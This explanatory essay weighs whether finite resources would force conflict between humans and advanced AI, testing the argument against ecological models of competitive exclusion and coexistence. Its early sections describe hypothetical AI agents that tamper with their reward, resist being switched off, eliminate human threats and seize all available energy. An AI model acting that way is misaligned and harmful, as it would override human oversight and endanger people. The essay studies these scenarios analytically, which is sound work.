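# Does competition for finite resources force conflict between humans and advanced AI?

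## What is the argument that finite resources force conflict?

The argument from finite resources is one of several reasons AI researchers give for expecting a very capable AI system to endanger humans. According to this argument, energy, matter and land come in fixed amounts, a powerful enough system could use more of them whatever its goal, and humans need some of them to survive, so the two must come into conflict. The system would not have to hate humans for this to happen.

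People who make this argument predict different outcomes. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries to bid up the prices of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford them, without any fighting. Other versions end in a takeover by force, and some claim only that humans and AI would be rivals. An argument that shows humans and AI would compete for resources may not show that they would fight over them, or that humans would lose them without a fight.

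### An agent that protects its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives an unusually explicit version of the argument. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to pick the actions that bring the most reward over time. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start with a puzzle about where reward comes from and discuss energy only later.

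Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and an agent receives the number the camera reads as its reward. Everything the agent has observed so far fits two hypotheses, that the reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera reads. A capable agent has good reason to find out which is right, and it can easily test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the agent selects actions that keep the camera reading a 1, and the state of the world matters to it only insofar as it affects the camera.

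Even if the camera already sees a 1, the agent can never be certain that it always will. An asteroid could hit the camera, or people could come to switch the agent off. Let p(E) be the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever if the agent uses an amount of energy E to protect it. If every addition to E raises p(E), however slightly, and nothing else counts in the agent's objective, then the best choice of E is all the energy there is. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that an agent that could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ would do so, an improvement of nine parts in ten million. A person would think that a waste of electricity, but the agent has no built-in sense that using energy is bad, and Cohen thinks it unclear how anyone would give it one. Writing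 for The Conversation, the researchers conclude that humans, who need energy to grow food, would be competing with such an agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth".

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview. The first is that the agent can form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person can. The second is that it plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values a test that sacrifices little reward. The third is that it has no overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis its designers had in mind, and the fourth is that it loses little by experimenting. The fifth is that, given a rich enough set of possible actions, some course of action would let it take over the world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game. Cohen grants that some of these can fail. A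 chess program would violate the assumption about bias, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler theory than one that includes a planet, a computer and an operator. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would lose a lot by experimenting. None of the six is about resources, so the argument has to add that energy is scarce and that humans and the agent would both run short of it.

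Cohen told the news site Motherboard, "In a world with finite resources, there's unavoidable competition for these resources." Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, quotes this remark along with the sentence before it, in which Cohen is "extremely uncertain about what would happen" if resources were infinite. So Cohen's reasoning depends partly on resources being finite. Tangermann also quotes a line from the paper on a good strategy for the agent, which is to "eliminate potential threats, and use all available energy to secure its computer". Of these two motives, only the need for energy depends on finite resources. An agent might attack people because they could switch it off, even if energy were free and endless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a more recent restatement of the reward-tampering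 problem, relies on this threat of shutdown to explain why an AI might disempower or eliminate humans.

### Why the goal is supposed not to matter

An older claim is that nearly any goal would lead a capable AI to seek resources. If so, replacing an agent that cares only about a number in front of a camera with one that has a less strange goal would do little to avoid conflict.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has a reason to break into computers and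 rob banks even though its goal is harmless. Where others already hold the resources, Omohundro expects such systems to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". These methods range from peaceful to violent, and the drive to acquire resources does not by itself determine which one a system would use.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the general idea its current name, instrumental convergence. The idea is that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, because those raise the chance of achieving almost any final goal. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, an agent could use basic matter and energy for practically any purpose, including building extra computers and defences. He adds that once a single self-replicating space probe could start a wave of colonisation, collecting more resources would take so little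 effort that even a tiny benefit would justify it.

The argument may also apply to modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep spending resources on checking the count for as long as it had nothing better to do. As in the camera case, the goal has a ceiling, but the agent can always become a little surer of having reached it. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. An AI might care about millions of odd things, and if even some of those preferences are open-ended, it would have more resources to spend on them if it didn't have to share the universe.

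Bostrom attaches conditions to the argument. An agent without easy ways to get or use resources may find that expanding isn't worthwhile. An agent among rivals of similar power faces strategic complications that Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands. Other philosophers doubt the argument's starting point. J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence using decision theory and concluded that if an agent's desires were picked at random, one should give no better than even odds that it would choose to acquire resources. One critic replied that Gallow's models contain no actions resembling the ones Bostrom had in mind.

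Even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right that a powerful AI would gather whatever resources it could, a further argument is needed to show that this would conflict with human interests. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on the mathematics of such behaviour, argues that because resources are finite and humans want them for purposes that most possible AI reward functions don't share, optimal decision-making "tends to conflict with human interests". The thesis presents this as speculation and acknowledges that there is as yet no formal understanding of if, when or why power-seeking would disempower others.

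### The steps in between

Written out in full, the route from finite resources to human extinction has at least five steps:

1. The resources that humans and the AI use are finite.
2. Those resources are limiting for both sides.
3. One side's gain is the other side's loss.
4. The stronger side does better by taking than by sharing.
5. Humans end up with too little to live on.

A resource is *finite* if its total amount or rate of supply is fixed, whether or not anyone runs short. The 200 spaces in a railway station car park, for example, are finite every day. A resource is *limiting* if its shortage holds back a competitor's growth or survival. The parking spaces are limiting at eight on a Monday morning, when drivers are circling, but not on a Sunday, when half of them are empty.

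So an argument from finite resources to conflict must also show that those resources are limiting. For Cohen's agent this is quick to show, since that agent always has a use for one more joule. For humans and an AI together it takes longer, because both have to run short of the same resource. Omohundro observes that most resources are ultimately in space, where humans currently use hardly any. An AI with easy access to space might be short of energy in general without particularly needing the sunlight that falls on wheat fields, or it might want both the energy in space and that sunlight.

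A situation is *zero-sum* if every gain to one side is an equal loss to the other, measured in what each side cares about. Poker among friends is zero-sum in money, because whatever one player wins, the others lose. Because value here means what each side cares about, dividing a fixed quantity of something isn't always zero-sum in value. For example, a dam might deliver 100 megawatt-hours a day to a village and a data centre. The village needs 10 to run its homes and has no use for more, while the data centre can use everything it gets.

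| Village receives | Data centre receives | What the village has | What the data centre has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | all it needs, and 40 to spare | half the supply |
| 10 | 90 | all it needs | nine tenths of the supply |
| 0 | 100 | no power | the whole supply |

On every line, each megawatt-hour that goes to one is unavailable to the other. But between the first line and the second, the data centre gains 40 and the village loses nothing it values, so a fixed total does not make every gain for one a loss for the other. Between the second line and the third, their interests directly conflict. A data centre that valued only its own supply would take the last 10 if it could do so at no disadvantage to itself. A passage in a debate published by Econlib (2016) makes the same point about an AI that wants only paperclips. Such an AI has nothing against you, but "leaving you alive represents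 an opportunity cost".

Asked in the podcast about two agents of roughly equal power, each guarding its own reward, Cohen expected them to cooperate rather than be "in some enormous competition", because most of the energy they used would benefit both. For example, a system for deflecting comets would protect both agents' cameras. Energy is just as finite in this scenario as in the one where humans starve, but the two parties' uses for it overlap more and their power is more evenly matched. Humans are still excluded from this cooperation. Press coverage such as Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* describes the human case as a zero-sum game that would be "fatal" to lose. If that description is accurate, it is because of the agent's values and strength as well as the limited supply of energy.

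The step about taking and sharing does not distinguish between two ways of harming a rival. In *exploitation competition*, one competitor harms another only by using up what the other needs. A commuter who takes the last parking space harms the next one to arrive, though the two never meet. In *interference competition*, one competitor harms another directly by attacking it or blocking its access, as when a driver puts traffic cones across three spaces to keep them for friends. *Conflict* means the use of force or coercion by one side against the other, such as a driver threatening to smash the windscreen of anyone who parks in "his" space.

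An AI could in principle remove the human food supply by seizing power stations. It could also do so without attacking anybody, by building year after year on the land and with the energy that farming needs. The argument ends with humans having too little to live on, and that outcome doesn't require the fighting that the word "conflict" suggests. Fighting doesn't guarantee that outcome either, since people have fought over many things without one side dying out.

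### Why ecology, and how far

Proponents have often borrowed from biology. Just before his prediction about robot industries, Moravec claims that species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors", and gives the marsupials of South America as an example. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) treats humans and AI agents that pursue their own survival as two species competing for finite resources under the survival of the fittest. If the comparison with species counts in favour of the argument, it seems fair to consider what ecologists have found about competitors, including those that didn't go extinct.

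Ecology can best test the argument's middle steps, from a shared limiting resource to one side's gain being the other's loss, and then to one side's disappearance. Ecologists have equations for these steps and can run the experiment with organisms in a jar. A species' *niche* is the set of conditions and resources it needs, together with its effects on them. Weekday commuters and Saturday market traders have different niches because they use the same car park at different times, so they seldom take spaces from each other. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) states the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that when two species occupy the same niche, even the slightest difference in reproductive rates will drive one of them extinct. This is the part of biology that sounds most like the argument about AI, but it applies only under certain conditions.

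The rest of the chain is less suited to the test. Whether energy is finite is a question for physics, and whether an AI would ever have enough of it depends on the AI's goals, which we can't infer from bacteria. Humans and AI also may not be simply competitors. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages that suffer shared failures and rely on humans to restore them. In their model, natural selection can favour AI that helps humans, provided that people direct their help to the systems that have benefited them. This advantage fades as AI systems become able to restore themselves, so the two populations would be partners for a while but might later become rivals.

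Ecology is least able to explain the choice between taking and sharing, because organisms such as barnacles can't negotiate with their neighbours. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that how likely an AI is to attack depends on what it expects to gain from attacking compared with cooperating. The comparison may well favour attack for an AI powerful enough to be certain of victory, but Shulman argues that if an AI could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity, its lower chance of winning is also a reason not to try.

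## When does competition for one resource drive a competitor out?

It is hard to tell in a pond whether two species could survive indefinitely on the same food, because a pond offers so many different places to live. Georgii Gause, a biologist in Moscow, tried to find out in glass tubes, using *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism that eats bacteria (Gause, 1934, *The Struggle for Existence*). Vito Volterra, Alfred Lotka and others had predicted from equations that if two species lived on the same food and one had any advantage, it would eventually drive the other out. Gause wanted to see whether that happened or whether the two would share the food and reach some kind of balance.

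### Gause's tubes

Gause started each tube with 20 individuals of one species, or 20 of each of two, in 5 cubic centimetres of weak salt solution. The food was a measured daily dose of bacteria, which couldn't multiply in that solution, so the supply was steady. Every day he stirred the tube and removed a tenth of the liquid, and with it a tenth of the *Paramecium*, which he counted and destroyed. He then replaced the old liquid with a fresh dose of food. Every other day he also rinsed the survivors in clean salt solution to stop waste building up.

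When each species lived alone, *Paramecium aurelia* levelled off at a total volume of 105 units and the larger *Paramecium caudatum* at 64. When Gause doubled the food, these totals roughly doubled, to 195 and 137, which is good evidence that food was the limiting resource.

In the mixed tubes both species grew at first. By the fifth day there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Gause had worked out that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would, almost exactly what the tube could support. From then on, one species could grow only if the other shrank. After each day's removal, *P. aurelia* grew back faster and took some of the food that had been sustaining *P. caudatum*. In the daily counts at the back of *The Struggle for Existence*, *P. caudatum* falls from 25 per sample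 on day 3 to none on day 16, when there were 220 *P. aurelia*.

*P. caudatum* declined in all three sets of tubes, but the counts show it reaching zero in only one, although Gause wrote that one species always displaced the other entirely. On double food, it was down to 9 per sample on day 16, when the record stops. In an earlier series, which used a salt solution that suited *Paramecium* less well, it had dropped from 124 to 20 by day 25 and was no longer clearly falling.

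*P. caudatum* did better alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, and the two coexisted. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook figure about these experiments, *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. *Gause and the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (2017), a blog post, adds that *P. caudatum* dominated the upper part of the tube, where there was more oxygen and more bacteria, while *P. bursaria* did better lower down. A blog post is weak evidence, but this detail fits a different experiment described in Gause's own book. *P. bursaria* ate yeast in that experiment, and Gause had to keep the liquid gently moving because the yeast otherwise sank to the bottom.

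So the same species dwindled beside one neighbour and persisted beside another. This complicates Moravec's claim that species almost never survive "superior competitors", because superiority seems to depend on the conditions in the tube. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that even between *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* the advantage can shift. *P. caudatum* has it when the contest depends on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* when it depends on resisting waste products. Gause suspected that *P. aurelia* had come out ahead in the original tubes because it could tolerate the waste of the particular bacterium he used as food.

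### Complete competitors

Ecologists often name the rule after Gause, though others had stated it earlier. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell wrote in 1904 that of two species with nearly the same food habits, "One will crowd out the other." In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the biologist Garrett Hardin collected these earlier statements and reduced the idea to four words: "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He admitted that all four were ambiguous, but he preferred openly vague wording because nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits.

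The familiar rule is that when two populations share a niche, the one that multiplies faster, however slightly, eventually displaces the other. His longer version adds that they must live in the same territory and must not interbreed. Two populations with identical needs on separate islands never compete, and populations that interbreed could merge instead of replacing each other. The rule also requires a shared niche, which *P. caudatum* and *P. bursaria* did not have, even though they lived in the same tube.

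The condition about speed would fail if two species were equally fast. Hardin dismissed this possibility with what he called the axiom of inequality, that no two things in the real world are precisely equal. If he is right, one species always has an edge, and the size of that edge affects only how long it takes to drive the other out.

To show why a tiny advantage is enough to drive a competitor out, Hardin imagined a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what they hold. Because the confiscations don't change the ratio between the two accounts, each year's interest shifts it further toward the depositor earning 2.01 per cent, who eventually has practically all the money.

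"In the end" can be a long time, though. If the two start with equal savings and the interest is paid annually, the luckier one needs about 70,000 years to become a thousand times richer than the other. Hardin had geological time in mind, and a small competitive difference may well be decisive over such periods, but it would be hard to notice over a century.

### The level at which a species breaks even

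Interest rates at Hardin's bank don't depend on how much the depositors hold, but organisms grow fast when food is plentiful and slowly when it is scarce. Both of Gause's species multiplied in the first few days. A rule for predicting the winner therefore has to specify the food level at which to compare the species.

Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, set out the classical proof, which does this by following the resource itself. Let R be the amount of the resource that is still lying around unused, such as the number of bacteria in a drop of water. A common formula for a species' growth rate is

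μR / (K + R)

where μ is the fastest rate at which the species can grow, and K is the level of R at which it grows at half that rate. A species with a small K copes well with scarcity. If its members die at a rate m, the population grows when μR/(K + R) is greater than m and shrinks when it is less. It breaks even when the two are equal:

μR / (K + R) = m

Multiplying out gives μR = mK + mR, and solving for R gives the break-even level, which ecologists write as R* (pronounced "R-star"):

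R* = mK / (μ − m)

This makes sense only if μ is greater than m, since otherwise the species would die out however much food it had.

For example, two species, A and B, might both have μ = 1 and m = 0.2 per day and differ only in K, which is 1 for A and 2 for B. Then R* is 0.2 × 1 / 0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.2 × 2 / 0.8 = 0.5 for B. If both start in small numbers with plenty of food, R falls as they multiply, and their net growth rates (growth minus deaths) change as follows.

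| Resource left, R | Net growth of A per day | Net growth of B per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.09 |

While R is above 0.5, both populations grow. Below 0.5, B shrinks while A keeps growing and using up the resource. A stops growing only when R falls to 0.25. At that level B grows at 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11 a day, and dies at 0.2 a day, so it halves roughly every eight days. A population of a million would be gone in about five months.

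A and B cannot coexist at steady numbers, because R would have to be 0.25 and 0.5 at the same time. Wang and Liu point out that the model allows only one exception, when the two species have exactly the same R*, which would take a perfect coincidence.

The species with the lowest R* wins, even if another grows faster when food is plentiful. Consider a third species, C, with μ = 2, K = 3 and the same death rate. When R is 2, C grows at 0.6 a day and outpaces A. But C's R* is 0.33, so A can still grow at some food levels too low to sustain C. Hardin's phrase "multiplies even the least bit faster" must therefore refer to growth under the scarcity that the competitors themselves create.

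### More food doesn't save the loser

In this model, a larger supply does not change who survives, so pointing out how much energy there is, especially in space, does not answer the argument about AI.

Suppose that 10 units of the resource arrive each day, and that A turns every unit it eats into one unit of itself. Once B is gone, A levels off at 50 units, because a fifth of A dies each day and the 10 new units replace that loss. If the supply doubles to 20 units a day, A grows until R, the level of unused resource, is back at 0.25. By then A has reached 100 units and eats all of the extra supply, so B would shrink just as fast as it did on the smaller supply.

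If doubling the supply raises R above 0.5, B grows until A has grown enough to bring R back down to 0.5. At that level, A grows by about 13 per cent a day, so the supply would have to keep expanding at least that fast forever to stop B from shrinking.

Gause saw much the same thing in his tubes. With double the food, *P. caudatum* reached 52 per sample instead of 25, and it lasted longer. But it declined from the fifth day, and *P. aurelia* ended up getting most of the benefit of the extra food.

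The result depends on A having a use for everything it can get. If A limited its own size to 30 units, R would settle at a higher level and B might survive on what was left. Cohen's agent would resemble A in this respect, because it always gains a little by spending one more joule on guarding its camera, but this doesn't show whether AI systems meet the model's other conditions.

### Exclusion without an attack

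In the equation for B, growth depends only on R and B's own three constants, so A affects B only by lowering R. If A were absent and a leak in the vessel kept R at 0.25, B would disappear at the same rate. A therefore drives B out through exploitation competition alone, without interference or conflict.

Gause drew a similar distinction. He called the struggle over bacteria "indirect competition" and covered predation in the next chapter. When he put *Paramecium* in a tube with *Didinium*, a predator that needs a fresh *Paramecium* about every three hours, and gave the prey nowhere to hide, the predators ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. *P. aurelia*, by contrast, could displace its rival and flourish without touching it.

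Competition in the first experiment may not have been purely indirect, because waste products seem to have helped decide the outcome. But the waste that Gause blamed came from the bacteria in the food. It may have made *P. caudatum* a poorer competitor, but *P. aurelia* wasn't using it to attack *P. caudatum*.

B disappears only if it keeps losing members. If the death rate were zero, R* would be zero for both species, and a shortage would stop B growing without making it shrink. Most of the losses in Gause's tubes occurred because he removed a tenth of the population every day. He had previously grown two species of yeast together without removing any or adding fresh food, and growth stopped with both species still present. A low level of the resource is fatal only to a competitor that has losses to replace, which includes anything that has to eat.

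### What the model takes for granted

The proof is short because the model leaves out a great deal. It needs at least the following conditions.

- A single resource limits both species. This can be hard to establish. Gause's yeast stopped growing while there was still plenty of sugar, because the alcohol it produced was killing its young buds. The sugar was finite but not limiting. When different resources limit the two species, both may survive.
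- The environment is constant. If the temperature or the supply keeps changing, the advantage may pass from one species to the other before either has died out.
- The environment is well mixed, so that every individual faces the same R. A tube with bacteria at the top and yeast at the bottom breaks this condition and the first one together.
- The species affect themselves and each other only through R. Wang and Liu simulated consumers that sometimes chase the same prey in twos. This makes growth depend on the number of consumers as well as on R, and two species then coexisted on one resource even though one had a death rate 8 per cent higher.
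- The constants μ, K and m never change. Gause bred his *Paramecium* as pure lines. A species that could evolve a lower K during the contest might save itself, or overtake the winner.
- There is enough time for the loser to disappear, and nobody arrives from outside to replace its losses.

*A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle* (Kalmykov and Kalmykov, 2012) quotes a similar list of conditions from the ecologist Palmer. He adds that rare species must get no advantage from being rare, and that the further a real situation departs from these conditions, the more species can coexist in it.

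Kalmykov and Kalmykov also doubt that a list like Palmer's is strict enough. They simulated two species spreading across a grid of 26 by 26 sites. The species needed the same things and reproduced at the same rate, but one always won any site that both tried to enter. Even so, from some starting positions both lasted indefinitely, because each individual's offspring landed in a pattern with gaps, and the weaker species spread through the gaps without having to compete for them. Its survival seems rather fragile, since it died out whenever the grid had an odd number of sites along each side. But the result does suggest that living in the same place on the same resource is not quite enough for exclusion, and that the weaker species also has to keep meeting the stronger one.

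### Can the principle be wrong?

The principle has so many conditions that a defender can always explain away a counterexample. If a researcher puts two similar species together and one dies out, the result counts as support for the principle, but if both survive, the researcher concludes that their niches must have differed and looks for the difference. The ecologists Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart warned in 1952 of "a danger of a circular process", and Hardin quotes their warning and agrees with it.

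He defended the procedure anyway, on two grounds. One is that biologists know very little about any given pair of species, so they have quite likely overlooked a difference. Thomas Park had spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some conditions it wasn't always the same one, and Park's team couldn't control the conditions well enough to get a consistent result. If experts can't predict which of two beetle species will survive in a container of flour, they can't be confident that two bird species in a forest have identical needs.

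Hardin also argued from a comparison with physics. Newton's first law holds that a body moves in a straight line unless a force acts on it. No one has ever seen a body free of all forces, because gravity reaches everywhere. When a body's path curves, physicists infer a force instead of giving up the law. They test the law only as part of a larger theory, and Hardin thought ecologists should treat exclusion the same way. He denied that facts could prove or disprove it directly, and he thought Gause had been mistaken to try.

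The comparison is fair, but it also shows what Hardin's principle lacked. Newton's first law is useful because a separate law, the law of gravitation, lets us calculate the force before observing the path. Hardin had no equivalent, so he could predict only that one of two species brought together would eliminate the other or that they would turn out to differ. It is hard to imagine an experiment with any other result. In this form, the principle would predict just as little about humans and AI.

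The R* rule lets a researcher predict which of two species will win before they meet, by growing each alone and measuring how far it draws the resource down. *Ingredients for protist coexistence* describes a modern experiment of this kind with *P. bursaria*, the species that had coexisted with *P. caudatum* in Gause's tubes. *P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cells, which researchers can remove. The experimenters grew it alongside each of two other bacteria-eating species, both with and without its algae. The competitors coexisted when *P. bursaria* had its algae, but one excluded the other when it did not. Both results matched the R* predictions, although chemicals released in the *P. bursaria* cultures also seem to have affected one of the competitors.

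The algae make carbohydrates, which probably feed their host. So Gause's *P. bursaria* may have had a food supply that *P. caudatum* couldn't reach, in addition to the yeast at the bottom of the tube.

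## How can competitors coexist on finite resources?

Tens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae that drift in open water, share the same small volume of lake water, though by the R* rule one species should take over. Nearly all of them live on light, carbon dioxide and the same dissolved nutrients. Turbulence keeps mixing them, so they can't easily divide up the water, and in summer the nutrients run so short that competition ought to be severe. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) pointed out that this coexistence can last a very long time. The mud of Linsley Pond in Connecticut contains the same dominant diatoms (algae with silica shells) throughout layers that took centuries or millennia to build up.

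Like Hardin, Hutchinson kept the exclusion principle and used it to ask which of its assumptions fails in a lake.

### When each side limits itself more

To describe coexistence, ecologists usually start from a pair of equations by Lotka and Volterra, which leave the resources out and track only the numbers of each species, N₁ and N₂:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

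The left-hand side is how fast a species' numbers change, and r is its growth rate per head without crowding. Each α (alpha) is the fraction of that growth lost for every individual present. The first subscript identifies the species that loses growth and the second identifies the species that causes the loss, so α₁₁ is the effect of species 1 on itself and α₁₂ is the effect of species 2 on species 1.

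Suppose species 2 has the place to itself. It grows until 1 − α₂₂N₂ = 0, which means it levels off at N₂ = 1/α₂₂. Then a few members of species 1 arrive, too few to affect anybody. Putting N₁ = 0 and N₂ = 1/α₂₂ into the brackets gives their growth rate per head:

r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂)

This is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. So species 1 can establish itself if species 2 limits its own growth more than it limits species 1's. Likewise, species 2 can establish itself if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. If both conditions hold, neither species can eliminate the other, because whichever becomes common limits its own growth while the other can still grow.

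For example, let α₁₁ and α₂₂ both be 1, α₁₂ be 0.5 and α₂₁ be 0.6. Either species alone levels off at 1 unit, which might be a million cells. When they live together, both stop growing when

N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 1 and 0.6N₁ + N₂ = 1

The second equation gives N₂ = 1 − 0.6N₁. Substituting that into the first gives 0.7N₁ = 0.5, so N₁ is about 0.71 and N₂ about 0.57. Each species has fewer members than it would have alone, so they do compete. But together they total 1.29, more than the 1.0 that either reaches alone. When species 2 moves in, species 1 loses 0.29 and species 2 gains 0.57, so in terms of numbers the outcome isn't zero-sum. The available resources haven't increased, so the two species together presumably use some that either one alone would leave.

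If all four alphas were 1, the two populations would be at equilibrium wherever N₁ + N₂ = 1, and every gain for one species would be an equal loss for the other. So a zero-sum contest is possible in this model, but it is a special case in which each individual, whatever its species, limits the growth of both species equally.

Species 2's survival depends on how strongly species 1 limits species 2 (α₂₁) and itself (α₁₁), not on how strongly species 2 limits species 1 (α₁₂). A species with no effect on its rival could therefore persist, provided the rival stops growing soon enough. By analogy, humans could coexist with an AI they couldn't match, but only if the AI's growth limited the AI more than it limited humans. The data centre that can use every megawatt-hour from the dam has no such limit until it has taken the whole supply.

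The alphas don't explain why one species harms another. Tilman (1980) complained in *Resources* that the equations describe competition more than they predict it, and that Gause had to rely on intuition to guess the effect of harmful substances on his two yeasts. In the version of the equations used here, the alphas also combine growth rates with crowding effects, so a low growth rate makes a species' alphas larger. *Towards the Integration of Niche and Network Theories*, by Godoy, Bartomeus and colleagues, separates the two, which makes it easier to see that a species with a low enough growth rate can die out even if each species crowds itself more than it crowds the other.

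### Recovery when rare

The derivation relied on a test that ecologists use well beyond these two equations. They ask whether each competitor, if reduced to low numbers, would grow again while its rival is at full strength. If both would, coexistence is stable.

An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require populations to settle at steady numbers. The ecologist Peter Chesson explains in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* that two populations can fluctuate forever and still coexist stably, as long as each tends to recover when its numbers are low. Being present at the same time isn't enough for stable coexistence. When all the alphas are 1, the two species can persist together for a long time, but neither tends to recover, so chance births and deaths change their numbers until one reaches zero.

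*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) describes cases where the test gives the wrong answer. Some species can't grow from low numbers even without a rival, perhaps because individuals can't find mates. Two such species both fail the test, yet they can coexist if both start out numerous. A newcomer may also pass the test by growing when rare, but then drive out the resident and die out itself because it couldn't live without the resident. And three species that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, may each recover from rarity, but their numbers may swing more and more widely, bringing them ever closer to extinction.

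The test is reliable for two species that follow the Lotka–Volterra equations. It may be too easy to pass for humans, since a few hundred survivors might multiply but could hardly keep a power grid or a hospital running.

### How large an advantage can coexistence survive?

Chesson rearranged the two conditions to separate how much the competitors get in each other's way from how much better one of them is. Niche overlap, written ρ (rho), is

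ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

and the competitive advantage of species 1 over species 2 is

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₁α₁₂)

Multiplying the two gives α₂₁/α₁₁, which has to be below 1 for species 2 to recover when rare. Dividing ρ by κ₁/κ₂ gives α₁₂/α₂₂, which has to be below 1 for species 1 to recover. So both persist if

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

In the worked example, ρ is √0.3, or about 0.55, and the advantage is √1.2, or about 1.10. Coexistence requires an advantage between 0.55 and 1.83, so the pair's advantage is well within the range.

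According to Chesson, a fitter species harms another only to the extent that their niches overlap. The larger its advantage, the smaller the overlap must be for the two to coexist.

| Niche overlap | The advantage must be below |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 |

Two competitors with an overlap of 0.9 can coexist only if they are almost evenly matched. If one has a tenfold advantage, the overlap must be below 0.1, and if it has a thousandfold advantage, the overlap must be below 0.001. On the face of it, coexisting with something vastly more capable would be difficult.

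The advantage in this condition depends on κ. In the resource model that Chesson uses, κ is the most a species could harvest minus what it needs to keep going, all divided by how sensitive its growth is to a change in resources. This isn't a measure of general ability, so being a thousand times faster at mathematics wouldn't by itself make an AI system's κ a thousand times larger. Nobody has measured these quantities for an AI system.

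An overlap of 0.001 also doesn't require the stronger species to leave the weaker one almost untouched. Let α₁₁ and α₂₂ be 1 again, and suppose that each unit of the stronger species halves the weaker one's growth, while each unit of the weaker species reduces the stronger one's growth by only half a millionth. The advantage is then 1,000 and the overlap is 0.0005, so both survive, and the weaker species keeps about half the numbers it would have alone. The overlap is tiny mostly because the weaker species hardly affects the stronger one.

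Real communities vary in how easily their species can coexist. Barabás and colleagues report a study of five grasslands in western North America, in which researchers tracked individual plants for 13 to 40 years. The average overlap was 0.29. At that overlap, species could coexist with an advantage of up to about 3.4, well above the average of 1.5. Among algae in a laboratory vessel with a steady flow of nutrients, almost all the advantages were below 1.3, but the overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, so only about half of the species should have been able to coexist.

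An overlap above 1 means that, on balance, the two species hold each other back more than they hold themselves back. Competition purely for resources can't produce this in Chesson's model, but it might happen if each species released a poison that only the other was sensitive to. When overlap is above 1 and neither species has much of an advantage, whichever is common first can keep the other out.

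### Dividing the resources

Competitors reduce their overlap most obviously by living on different things, and the division doesn't have to be complete. Consider two finches that both eat small seeds and large seeds. Finch A is twice as good at finding small ones, and finch B is twice as good at finding large ones. If each kind of seed stands at a level of 1 when nobody is eating it, their incomes are

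A: 2 × small + 1 × large

B: 1 × small + 2 × large

Suppose both types of finch need an income of 1 to replace their losses, and each finch lowers the level of each seed in proportion to how good it is at finding that seed. When N finches of type A live alone, small seeds fall to 1 − 2N and large seeds to 1 − N. Each finch's income is therefore 3 − 5N, which equals 1 when N is 0.4. At that point, small seeds are at 0.2 and large seeds are at 0.6. An incoming finch of type B would have an income of 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4, more than it needs, so B's population can grow.

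The overlap here is 0.8, so A and B eat mostly the same food. B could still survive with needs up to 40 per cent greater than A's, because A has eaten mainly the food it is good at finding, which limits its own growth more than B's.

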